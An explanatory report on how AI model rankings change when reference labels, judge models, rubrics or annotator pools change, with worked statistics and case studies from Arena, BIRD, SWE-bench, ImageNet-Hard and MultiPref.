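# How fragile are model rankings to the choice of reference labels and rubrics?

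## What is a model ranking made of, and what does it mean to call it fragile?

A model ranking, or leaderboard, lists AI models in order of how well they do on the same tasks. Developers quote these rankings when they release a model, and customers use them to choose one. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that companies' release documents, independent auditors and regulatory frameworks such as the EU AI Act also draw on safety benchmark results.

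To rank models, someone has to decide what counts as a good output, by writing down correct answers, collecting votes, or giving another model criteria to judge by. A ranking is fragile to the extent that a different but equally reasonable decision would change the order. The alternative has to be reasonable because judging at random would scramble any ranking, whether or not it was fragile.

### From one prompt to a place in the list

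Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where people type a request, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, took 4,000 of these comparisons among nine models and had five judge models decide them again. A judge model is a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. Their procedure is a good one to follow because every step is written down.

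The judge model receives the request, both responses without the names of the models that wrote them, and the question "Which response better serves the user's request?" That question is the whole rubric, meaning the written criteria for the judgment. Other rubrics are much longer and include weights and score levels. The judge model writes a short justification and ends with A, B or tie. Han and Kim repeat the question with the responses in the opposite order and record a tie unless both verdicts pick the same model. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averaging these values over all comparisons between two models, about 120 per pair here, gives a win rate. A statistical fit turns the win rates into one score per model, and sorting the scores gives the ranks.

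Almost every step could have been different. The original human vote could replace the judge model's verdict, since either can serve as the reference label, the verdict taken as correct for an item. Han and Kim could have discarded contradictory verdicts instead of counting them as ties, and they describe their rule as "one of several reasonable choices". The scoring protocol is everything that turns an output into a score: the labels or the judge, the rubric, the prompt around it, the scale and any threshold.

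Protocols differ widely even among benchmarks that seem to share an aim. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five safety benchmarks that all draw their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. HarmEval's scorer marks, yes or no, whether a response raises an ethical concern. The HEx-PHI scorer grades compliance with a harmful request from 1 to 5, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell count a 4 or 5 as unsafe. StrongREJECT combines refusal, specificity and convincingness into a score between 0 and 1.

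### Where the reference labels come from

The simplest source is an answer key, a set of stored correct answers or code tests that software uses to mark each output. MathArena, a site that tests models on new mathematics problems, has leaderboards scored this way. In an April 2026 newsletter, Doroshenko listed the model Kimi K2.6 third of 26 on MathArena's January problem set, with a score of 71.74.

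Arena (2026) ranks models using human votes. On 22 November 2026, its text board listed 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520. The annotator pool, meaning the people whose labels or votes go into the ranking, is whoever visits the site. Only votes cast while the models are still anonymous count, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

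Other boards, now including one of Arena's, take their labels from a judge model. Arena's "Bash Reliability" board ranks AI agents by how rarely they make mistakes with typed computer commands. Until October 2026, fixed rules determined whether the agent was at fault when a command failed. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a judge model now decides this based on each command's purpose and outcome. On the same day, Arena also changed the score from the number of turns an agent needed to recover to the number of failures per command, and reported that "many models have shifted". Because Arena made both changes at once, the announcement doesn't show how much of the shift the new judge caused.

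### From wins and losses to scores

With an answer key the score is usually just the share of correct answers. Pairwise votes need more work, because no model meets every other model equally often. The site first used Elo ratings, the system from chess, but these depend heavily on the order in which the votes come in, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, describes the replacement, a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each AI model i gets a single strength, its Bradley–Terry score θᵢ, and its chance of beating model j depends only on the difference between their scores:

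P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two models with equal scores each have a one-half chance of winning a vote, and a model that leads by 1.1 has about a three-quarters chance. A computer fits the scores by searching for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Arena's version in detail. Adding the same number to every θ doesn't change the predictions, so Arena fixes one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and places the rest relative to it. Arena also stretches the scale to resemble chess ratings. Neither step changes any model's rank. On the chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a seven-point lead like Gemini 4 Carbon's means winning about 51 comparisons in 100.

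*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names two of the assumptions behind the fit, that the comparisons are an unbiased sample and that some chain of comparisons links every model to every other. The fit also gives each model a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It still has to rank the models in the cycle, and where each one lands then depends on which pairs were compared most often.

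An analyst can turn the same votes into a ranking in more than one way. Ties can be counted as one win and one loss, as Arena does, or dropped. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, refitted the votes with extra terms for a response's length and its headers, bold text and lists, to separate a model's strength from its style. Arena also publishes a version of the text board without that correction. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of session and added two more terms for them. One adjusts for a bias towards the response on the left, and the other for an advantage held by models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. LMArena, as the company then called itself, has released its ranking code, so outsiders can try such variants on its public vote data.

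### Counting the pairs that trade places

Two protocols give two rankings of the same models, and Kendall's tau is a common way to say how far apart they are. It looks at every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered oppositely) / all pairs

A ranking of n models contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is reversed if its two models trade order when one part of the scoring protocol changes. Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and 0 when half the pairs are reversed. If there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, which is easier to picture than τ.

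Nine models make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.67 between two rankings means that they order six pairs, or one in six, differently. Han and Kim compared each judge model's ranking with the ranking from the human votes. Tau was 0.89 for two of the judges (two reversed pairs), 0.67 for another two (six pairs) and 0.17 for the last (fifteen pairs).

Tau does not depend on where in the list the reversals fall. If the top model of nine drops to seventh place and the other eight keep their order, six pairs are reversed. Reversing the order of only the bottom four models also reverses six pairs, so tau is the same in both cases. A buyer who wants the best model would care only about the first change.

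"The ranking changed" can mean that scores changed, that at least two models switched order, or that a different model now comes first. A new leader requires at least two models to switch order, which requires scores to change. But scores can change without affecting the order, and the order can change lower down without affecting the leader. Much of the disagreement over whether rankings are fragile comes from people treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

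### More votes or another yardstick

If one model leads another by a few points, the lead might be luck, and another batch of prompts or votes handled the same way might have put the other model ahead. Or the lead might be real under this protocol but disappear under a different one applied to the same outputs.

Ordinary error bars measure only sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In a copy of the text board from 18 November 2026, Arena gives the top model 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, from 4,273 votes, and the runner-up 1,522, plus or minus 5, from 20,779 votes. The runner-up has about five times as many votes and so about half the margin of error. (Arena also converts these margins into rank intervals, the range of positions a model could plausibly hold.) With enough votes, the margin would shrink to almost nothing, and the scores would show very precisely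 what Arena's visitors prefer under Arena's current fit. They still wouldn't show whether a panel of specialists would put the same model first.

Telling the two sources of doubt apart requires holding one fixed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell generated each response once and gave the same text to all five scorers, so a disagreement between scorers cannot come from chance variation in the responses. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) separates the two sources on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares each model's responses with those of one fixed opponent. Between two and seven of the nine neighbouring pairs of positions were statistically indistinguishable because there were too few prompts, a limit that even a perfectly consistent judge would share. Replacing a Gemini judge with Claude Sonnet gave a tau of 0.42 to 0.64 between the two rankings, which means that 18 to 29 per cent of model pairs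 came out in the opposite order, though these figures are sensitive to some candidate answers having been cut short.

The fixed opponent on such a leaderboard is also part of the protocol. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* tried various models as the opponent, and across a dozen of them the resulting rankings' tau correlation with Arena's human ranking ranged from 0.43 to 0.54.

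Noise in the labels can lower tau, so a low tau does not by itself prove that two yardsticks measure different things. Han and Kim ran part of their sample three times, and the judge models gave the same verdict every time on 81 to 100 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the judge. They also simulated judges that disagreed with the voters as often as the real ones did, but at random, and every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. With only nine models, random disagreement could therefore account for the reversals. Finding a systematic difference requires looking at which models each judge moves up or down.

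### Severity and model-by-judge interaction

Take three imaginary models and three imaginary judges who score them out of 100.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 72 | 68 |
| Model B | 75 | 67 | 71 |
| Model C | 70 | 62 | 62 |
| Average | 75 | 67 | 67 |

Judge 2 takes eight points off every model. All the scores change and no rank does. This is severity: how harshly a judge scores all models alike. Judge 3 is just as severe on average but takes twelve points from A, four from B and eight from C, and B moves into first place. Take away the common eight points and what remains is −4 for A, +4 for B and 0 for C. That remainder is the model-by-judge interaction, the part of a judge's scoring that favours some models over others. (Variance components, a later topic, measure how large it is across many judges.)

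Two models switch places when the judge's scoring favours the trailing model by more than the original gap between them. B trailed A by five points and gained eight on it, so B moved ahead, while C trailed A by ten, gained four and stayed behind. When two models have nearly equal scores, even a very slight interaction can reverse their order.

Han and Kim found this kind of interaction among real judges. They measured how much more each judge model favoured a company's models than the human voters did, on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1. For Anthropic's models, the figure was +0.245 when OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judged and −0.104 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Haiku is itself an Anthropic model, so a simple tendency to favour models from the judge's own company does not explain the pattern. The Claude Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while the voters ranked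 it seventh. These results do not show whether the voters or the judges were right.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, explain the difference with a simple model in which a judge's score for an item x is g(w·z(x) + b). The term z(x) is the judge's assessment of the item on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, w holds the criteria's weights, b is an overall offset, and g is an increasing function that maps the sum onto the score scale. Changing b changes the judge's severity, which recalibration can undo. Changing the relative weights can reverse the order of two items, and no formula applied to the old scores can recover the new order, because items with the same old score may now have different scores.

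Scorers can differ greatly in severity. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell scored responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts with that benchmark's own scorer, 97 per cent counted as unsafe. With JailbreakBench's scorer, about 12 per cent of the same responses did. Accurate judges also differ: *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs with accuracies between 92.7 and 98.3 per cent and found that they varied in leniency. It is hard, however, to show that severity changes a ranking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay marking, found that severity affected absolute scores but could not show that it changed a ranking. That ranking was of judges rather than the models they judge, and the test could have missed small effects.

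A judge's severity can change the ranking when the protocol includes a threshold. Suppose the pass mark is 4 out of 5, and model A scores 4 on each of four items while model B scores 5, 5, 2 and 2. A passes all four items and B passes two. A judge who is one point harsher on every item gives A four 3s and B 4, 4, 1 and 1. A now passes none and B still passes two, so B ranks above A, even though A has the higher average under both judges.

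Scores can also be too similar to distinguish the things being scored. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer gave a rate of 97 per cent unsafe, which left hardly any room for models to differ, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell dropped it from their comparison of ranks. Zhang and Yang found an extreme case when they replaced one version of the model Mistral Small with the next as a judge of research proposals. The new version still wrote a specific justification for each proposal but gave 93 per cent of them the same score.

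## What happens to a ranking when the answer key is corrected?

Software applies an answer key to every model in the same way, but people write the keys, and some of the answers are wrong. Even a few errors can reorder a ranking if they lower some models' scores more than others. The ranking can stay the same despite many errors if they lower every model's score by about the same amount.

### Errors that cost every model the same

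Suppose a model truly answers a share a of the questions correctly, and a share e of the keys is wrong, scattered at random. Where the key is right, the model gets credit for being right. Where the key is wrong, a right answer gets nothing, and a wrong answer gets credit only if it happens to match the key. Call the chance of that match m, and suppose it is the same for every model. The expected score is

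(1 − e)a + em(1 − a) = em + (1 − e − em)a

The first em is the same for everyone and cancels when two models are compared:

observed gap = (1 − e − em) × true gap

If 30 per cent of keys are wrong (e = 0.3) and a wrong answer has a 10 per cent chance of matching a wrong key (m = 0.1), a model that is right on 80 per cent of questions scores 56.6 per cent and one that is right on 70 per cent scores 49.9 per cent. The wrong keys shrink a ten-point lead to 6.7 points. The expected order reverses only if e(1 + m) exceeds 1. Even if every wrong answer matched a wrong key (m = 1), more than half the keys would have to be wrong for that to happen.

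Such errors still make ties and accidental swaps more likely, because they shrink the gap between models' scores while the random variation from the choice of test questions does not shrink with it.

Coding benchmarks often have a one-sided version of the problem, because their tests accept some wrong programs. If a wrong program passes with the same probability w whichever model wrote it, a model with true accuracy a has an expected score of a + w(1 − a). The expected gap between two models is then 1 − w times the true gap, so the better model again stays ahead on average.

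### Errors that favour some models

Errors in the answer key systematically reverse a ranking only if they help one model more than another. With 30 per cent of the keys still wrong, a model that is right on 74 per cent of questions and rarely repeats the key's mistakes (m = 0.1) scores 52.6. A model that is right on only 70 per cent, but whose wrong answers match the wrong keys half the time (m = 0.5), scores 53.5 and ranks first.

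This can happen innocently, if a model has learned to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. It can also come from tuning, because developers who train on data containing the same errors, or who keep whichever version scores best on the public test, select for those errors too.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions where stronger models were less likely to match the answer key. For each question, they fitted two curves of the chance of a match against model ability, one rising to certainty for the strongest models and the other falling to zero. They flagged the question if the falling curve fitted better. Several strong models then judged the labels of the 200 most suspicious questions, and GPT-5.4 combined their judgments, which rated 95 per cent of the labels wrong.

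Land and Bikel then checked which models agreed with the wrong labels. Most reward models, which developers train to score responses as people would, agreed with them about 38 per cent of the time. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a high scorer on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, did so 78 per cent of the time. Its developers had trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks' sources. They may also have tuned it, directly or indirectly, to the benchmarks, but the responses alone aren't enough to tell which of these explains the high rate.

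### The BIRD leaderboard

BIRD is a benchmark for agents that turn English questions into SQL database queries. Software runs the agent's query and the annotators' query on the same database and gives credit if the results match. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited BIRD's Mini-Dev subset and a second benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow.

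The team first built an AI reviewer on OpenAI's o3 model. The reviewer ran its own test queries against the database and wrote a report on each question. Two researchers independently checked every question the reviewer flagged, and all four team members discussed any disagreement. They then searched the same databases for repeats of each error and, for BIRD, added the errors from an earlier audit. They found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD questions (52.8 per cent) and in 76 of the 121 Spider questions with public answers (62.8 per cent).

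| Type of error | Example from BIRD | Share of faulty BIRD questions | Share of faulty Spider questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | The question excludes the end points of a range and the query includes them | 29% | 49% |
| The query misreads the database | A query about schools also counts school districts | 58% | 58% |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | "K-12" taken to mean grades 1 to 12, without kindergarten | 11% | 12% |
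| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to either of two tables | 30% | 24% |

(Some questions have several errors, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.)

To test how the errors affected the ranking, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's 1,534 development questions, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected versions. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 per cent and from seventh place to a tie for first with GenaSQL. Contextual-SQL dropped from 73 to 71 per cent and from first place to seventh. MAC-SQL climbed nine places, while GSR and OpenSearch-SQL each fell nine. Based on the published scores, 42 of the 120 pairs of agents swapped order, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was about 0.2.

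Correcting the labels probably changed the ranking because the errors affected some agents more than others. On average, the corrections turned 16 of an agent's answers from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, but both numbers varied widely between agents. Contextual-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL, the top two before correction, each lost credit for 14 answers, more than any other agent, while MAC-SQL lost credit for three. The former leaders seem to have owed part of their advantage to matching wrong answers in the key.

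One reason rankings change is that some agents lose credit for answers that repeated the annotators' mistakes. SFT CodeS-15B, whose score fell from 56 to 52, had left the keyword DISTINCT out of two queries and so counted duplicates. The annotators had made the same mistake on both questions. CHESS had counted correctly, so the correction took the credit from SFT CodeS-15B and gave it to CHESS.

### How much can 100 questions bear?

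Jin and colleagues report two Spearman correlations, which use the same scale as Kendall's tau. The ranking on the original 100 questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full uncorrected development set, but at only 0.32 with the ranking on the same 100 after correction. The first figure gives a rough idea of how much a small sample alone changes the order, and the correction changed it considerably more.

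With only 16 agents, though, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95 per cent interval of very roughly −0.2 to 0.7. Ten of the agents also had original scores within six points of each other, on a test where each question is worth one point and a score near 60 has a standard error of about five. In 20 of the 42 reversed pairs, the original lead was four points or less and may have been due to luck. In the seven reversed pairs that had been at least ten points apart, the agent that lost its lead was always Contextual-SQL or OpenSearch-SQL.

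Besides correcting the answer key, Jin and colleagues rewrote 19 questions and 17 pieces of background information and edited the database for six questions, so the agents were partly taking a different test. But correcting the key alone was enough to reorder the ranking. In a version where people repaired only the SQL answers, the published scores show that 36 of the 120 pairs of agents switched order relative to the original, and Contextual-SQL fell to thirteenth.

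The new ranking depends on how the answer key is corrected. The ranking from the SQL-only repair had a correlation of just 0.59 with the ranking from the full correction. When a question is ambiguous, one person may rewrite the question and another may write a query that fits the original wording, and both repairs are reasonable. CHESS came first under all four sets of corrections that Jin and colleagues tried, so its rise is fairly believable, but 100 questions are too few to establish the order in the middle of the table.

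### Does the hidden test set have the same errors?

BIRD's official leaderboard uses a separate test set with hidden answers. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) tried to work out whether those answers are any better.

They started with the public development set. Their system, SALUS, has four language models write their own SQL for each question. It then applies 44 simple rules, most of which compare the models' queries and results with the stored answer, and learns which models to trust on which kinds of query. SALUS flagged 37.2 per cent of the questions in BIRD's November 2025 release. On 200 questions that people had checked by hand, it caught 86 per cent of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the good ones. Allowing for both kinds of mistake gives an estimated error rate of

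(0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09) ≈ 0.37

with a 95 per cent interval of 30 to 43 per cent. BIRD's maintainers had reviewed the set before that release, but 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found in their random sample were still there. Other audits of BIRD give rates from 7 to more than 50 per cent, partly because they define an error differently.

Zhou and colleagues could not see the hidden answers, so they argue indirectly. An error rate of 37 per cent means about 564 wrong answers among 1,534. Correcting one can change the gap between two systems by at most two questions, when one system gains the point and the other loses it. If every correction did this, in a random direction, the change in the gap would have a standard deviation of 2√564 / 1,534, or 3.1 percentage points. A lead would need to be about 5.09 points to be safe at 95 per cent confidence, and the top system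 leads each of the next 20 by less.

Under this model, the order of many closely scored pairs of systems on the development set is little better than chance. The expected Kendall's tau between the development ranking of the top 30 systems and a ranking on a test set with no label errors is therefore only 0.41. The actual tau was 0.664. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the hidden test answers contain similar errors, which raise the same systems' scores.

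This is weak evidence. They acknowledge that 3.1 points is an upper bound and that their model may overstate the noise. If half the corrections moved the gap by one question and half left it unchanged, the standard deviation would be 1.1 points and a lead of 1.8 would be safe. Fewer pairs would then be coin tosses, and the expected tau would rise towards the observed one. The model also assumes that corrections leave a gap unchanged on average, but errors that affected every system equally would have shrunk the gap, and correcting them would widen it. Two rankings may also agree simply because some systems are better than others. The estimate for the public set is much better supported than the inference about the hidden set.

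### Stronger tests for coding agents

SWE-bench gives a coding agent a reported problem from a real software project and grades the agent's patch by running tests. The tests come from the developers who fixed the problem and often miss mistakes those developers did not make.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests, reviewed the suspicious cases by hand and repaired the software that reads the test logs. On the 300-problem Lite version, 18 of 44 agents changed rank, and on the 500-problem Verified version 11 of 45 did. Most of the Lite changes were swaps between agents less than a point apart, and the first six places stayed the same. On Verified, Amazon's agent had led devlo, another agent, by 55.0 to 54.2 per cent. Seven of Amazon's patches and three of devlo's turned out to be wrong, which left the two tied at 53.6 per cent.

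In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), a second team with the same first author, made the SWE-bench Verified tests much stricter. They had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, and then write tests to catch them. When they applied the new tests to the benchmark's top 30 agents, they rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, almost one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The previous runner-up moved into first place with 65.4 per cent.

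The top five agents had started within 2.4 points of each other, though, and the old and new rankings of all 30 still had a Spearman correlation of 0.82. The same team also applied the earlier UTBoost tests to these agents. Twenty-four of the 30 changed position, but the correlation was 0.98 because hardly any moved far. The number of agents that change position is therefore a poor measure of how much a ranking has changed.

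The stronger tests can only lower scores, because the team re-ran only patches that had already passed. A good patch that the original tests wrongly rejected stays rejected. In 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests required incidental details of the developers' fix. The team repaired these tests. When it instead left out the new tests for those 53 problems, the correlation rose to 0.86. Some of the leader's fall would also be expected of any leader, since the agent in first place is more likely than most to have had some undeserved passes. OpenAI explained in a February 2026 post, which *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites, why it no longer evaluates models on SWE-bench Verified.

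*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a much more extreme case of lenient scoring. The benchmark τ-bench scores a task by comparing the database an agent leaves behind with the one a reference solution would produce. Its scoring function overwrites the agent's database with the reference result and never restores it. Chen's software scored each run again after this overwrite, so it compared the reference result with itself and nearly every run passed.

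When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the success rate over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent. Each of the four agents dropped by between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. The error was in Chen's second scoring pass and did not affect the scores from τ-bench's own software. The new leader's position is not very secure, because the comparison covers only four agents and 30 tasks.

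### Corrections that barely moved the order

A ranking can also stay nearly the same when many wrong labels are corrected. ImageNet-Hard is a set of images that an earlier model could not classify. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) matched about half of these images to new human labels and found that 32 per cent of the matched images had no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo then re-scored 103 image classifiers, accepting only the classes that people had found in each image. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.93, which means that three or four in every hundred pairs of classifiers changed order. No classifier in the top ten moved more than two places.

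The best classifier's score hardly changed either, rising from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent, although many individual verdicts did. It gained credit for 26 per cent of its former errors and lost credit for 13 per cent of its former successes, where it had named something that wasn't in the picture. The contrast with BIRD is probably due largely to which models were compared. Guo's classifiers range from ordinary convolutional networks to models pretrained on billions of images, and many pairs must therefore have had very different scores to begin with.

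Two smaller studies also found modest changes. *KnowVis* (2026) corrected a judge model's errors by hand for five text-to-image models. The leader stayed first, and the order flipped in one of the ten pairs of models. *BenchMarker* (2026) ranked ten language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks before and after removing flawed questions. Removing questions that had leaked onto the web, or that models could answer by a shortcut, changed no ranks. Removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of questions at random.

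Guo describes an earlier audit of ten test sets, in which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) showed that label errors can change model rankings. Land and Bikel cite a similar finding by Gema and colleagues (2025), who re-annotated part of the general-knowledge test MMLU and released the result as MMLU-Redux.

Harder tests can also have wrong answers in their keys, and choosing questions that models fail can increase their share. Good models tend to fail a question with a wrong key, just as they fail a hard one, so this selection keeps both. Guo took ImageNet's validation images, of which 11 per cent have wrong labels, and kept only those that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of these, 61 per cent had wrong labels. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, was also filtered to remove questions that current models could answer. Guo's percentages are for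 images and don't carry over to this exam, but they are a good reason to check its answer key before giving much weight to small differences between models.

Answer keys are hardest to check when the questions are most difficult. One of Land and Bikel's seven benchmarks was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts. Judging its answers takes expertise in each field, so Land and Bikel assumed its key was right when they calculated accuracy.

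## Does it matter which people supply the labels?

Many tasks have no answer key, so benchmark builders ask people which response is better. They can hire crowdworkers, who do small tasks online, or specialists, who cost more and may want different things from a response. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested whether this choice changes a ranking.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

Jha used MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons among six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every comparison. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 per cent of the items, so about half the dataset has no expert verdict without a rule for split votes. To avoid needing such a rule, Jha kept only 2,885 items in the main analysis, those on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other.

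Even on these items, the two pools gave different labels 23.6 per cent of the time and named opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. (The other differences involve a tie.) But when Jha ranked the six models by their average results, both pools' labels gave the same order. The rankings also matched on MT-Bench, an older benchmark with a different set of six models, even though its creators and the experts they recruited named opposite winners on 8.5 per cent of 246 items. Researchers who test search engines have long seen rankings stay stable when people disagree about individual items, as this report discusses later.

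Disagreement between pools of labellers, like errors in an answer key, changes the model ranking only if it favours some models over others. Here most of it seems to have cancelled out.

The rule for split votes can matter more than the annotator pool, since a poorly chosen rule changed this ranking and a new pool did not. On all 10,461 items, calling every split a tie gives opposite winners on 2.5 per cent of items. Choosing A whenever either annotator chose it, and otherwise B, raises this to 29.8 per cent. The models' order is the same under both rules. But a rule that prefers A, then a tie, then B reverses four of the 15 pairs of models, while the opposite order of preference reverses none. Jha attributes this result to an imbalance in MultiPref, which has 1.78 labels for B for every label for A. No leaderboard used the rule that reversed the four pairs.

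### What would happen with more models?

Identical rankings could mean that the pools agree about the models, or just that no two models were close enough to swap places. To find out which, Jha measured how much each model's win rate changed when crowd labels replaced expert labels. The changes ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

Whether two models swap depends on the difference between their changes, which has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If these differences follow a normal distribution, two models g points apart swap with probability

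p = 1 − Φ(g / 2.6)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. Models 4.3 points apart have a 5 per cent chance of swapping. The closest pair in the MultiPref ranking were 0.8 points apart and had a 38 per cent chance.

Jha then imagined larger leaderboards, with K models spaced evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points from top to bottom. There are K − 1 pairs of neighbours, and if each pair swaps independently, the chance of at least one swap is

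1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1)

which reproduces Jha's figures. With ten models, for example, neighbours are 2.2 points apart, p is about 0.2, and the chance is 0.86. In the table below, the last two columns are not Jha's but follow from the same assumptions.

| Models | Gap between neighbours (points) | Chance that at least one model moves | Expected reversed pairs | Expected Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
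| 6 | 4.0 | 0.28 | 0.3 of 15 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.86 | 2 of 45 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.9997 | 13 of 190 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 104 of 1,225 | 0.83 |

If a leaderboard with 20 or more models switched to different annotators, at least one model would almost certainly change rank. But even with 50 models, the old and new annotators would order more than nine in ten pairs of models the same way. Most of the reversals would be between models that were nearly tied.

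The calculation assumes that the changes are normal and independent across models, and its standard deviation comes from six models on one dataset. If a pool's taste moves similar models in the same direction, perhaps because they write in a similar style, their order will change less often than calculated. The calculation also assumes even spacing, which makes the ranking look more stable. Real leaderboards bunch models more tightly, so Jha treats the probabilities as lower bounds.

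Jha's check on the calculation is weaker than it looks. When Jha resampled the MultiPref items at random, the expert and crowd rankings differed in 28 per cent of the resamples, which matches the 0.28 in the table. But the six real models aren't evenly spaced. One gap is 11.1 points and the other four are below three, and with those gaps the formula gives about 0.6. The closest pair alone is supposed to have a 38 per cent chance of swapping, and a whole ranking can't be less likely to change than one of its pairs. The match is probably a coincidence, because resampling items keeps the same two pools of labellers and so doesn't test what happens when new pools are drawn. Larger leaderboards are still more exposed to ranking changes, but the exact probabilities are rough.

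A judge model's measured agreement with humans also depends partly on which humans supply the labels. Jha had three judge models label a sample of MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points.

### When experts and the public disagree about the order

In machine translation, changing who rates the translations has changed a ranking. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowdworkers and professional translators rate the same translations from 0 to 6. For each of two language pairs, the translations came from ten sources, mostly machine systems plus some human translators. For English to German, the two groups' published average ratings put only three of the 45 pairs of sources in opposite orders. For Chinese to English, they put 17 in opposite orders, and the system crowdworkers rated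 highest came seventh in the professionals' ratings.

Close scores explain a lot of this difference. The professionals gave the eight Chinese–English machine systems averages between 3.89 and 4.03, so tiny changes could reorder them. But close scores don't explain why the crowd ranked one of the two human translators seventh. The professionals put both clearly ahead of the machines, at 4.29 and 4.34, so the crowd apparently missed a difference that professionals could see.

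On matters of taste, it's harder to say that one pool of labelers is right. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and people with graduate training in creative writing to write short passages in the style of famous authors. 28 readers with the same training and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing who wrote them. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers thought the AI writing was better.

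The team then trained a model on each author's complete works, and both groups preferred the AI's writing. Their statistical model puts the chance of preferring the AI passage on quality at 58 per cent for a trained reader and 70 per cent for a general reader. In similar comparisons in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the gap between expert and lay preferences on quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after this kind of training. So the effect of changing the readers depends on what they're comparing. Both studies compare AI with people, and the gap between two AI models might be smaller.

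*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers an explanation for such conflicts. It models a reader's judgment as a weighted sum of text features, much as Zhang and Yang did for judge models, and finds two main types of readers with different weights. One type, mostly lay readers, prioritizes rich language and readability.

### Age, ethnicity and politics

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe HUMAINE, the largest of these comparisons between groups of people. They ranked 28 models using the judgments of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that it matters who the participants are.

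Each participant picked a topic and talked to two unnamed models for at least three turns, with every message going to both. The participant then chose the better model, or a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities. The team recruited participants for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in each country. It collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group, which is only about 130 to 190 per model.

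To get more out of these numbers, Petrova and colleagues fitted all the groups together with an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. An AI model's strength with a particular voter is

θ + (u_age + u_ethnicity + u_politics) / √3

Here θ is its overall strength, and each u is an adjustment for one of the groups the voter belongs to. The fit pulls the adjustments towards zero unless the data support them, so a few odd votes don't produce a large swing. The overall ranking weights the groups by their share of the population in census data.

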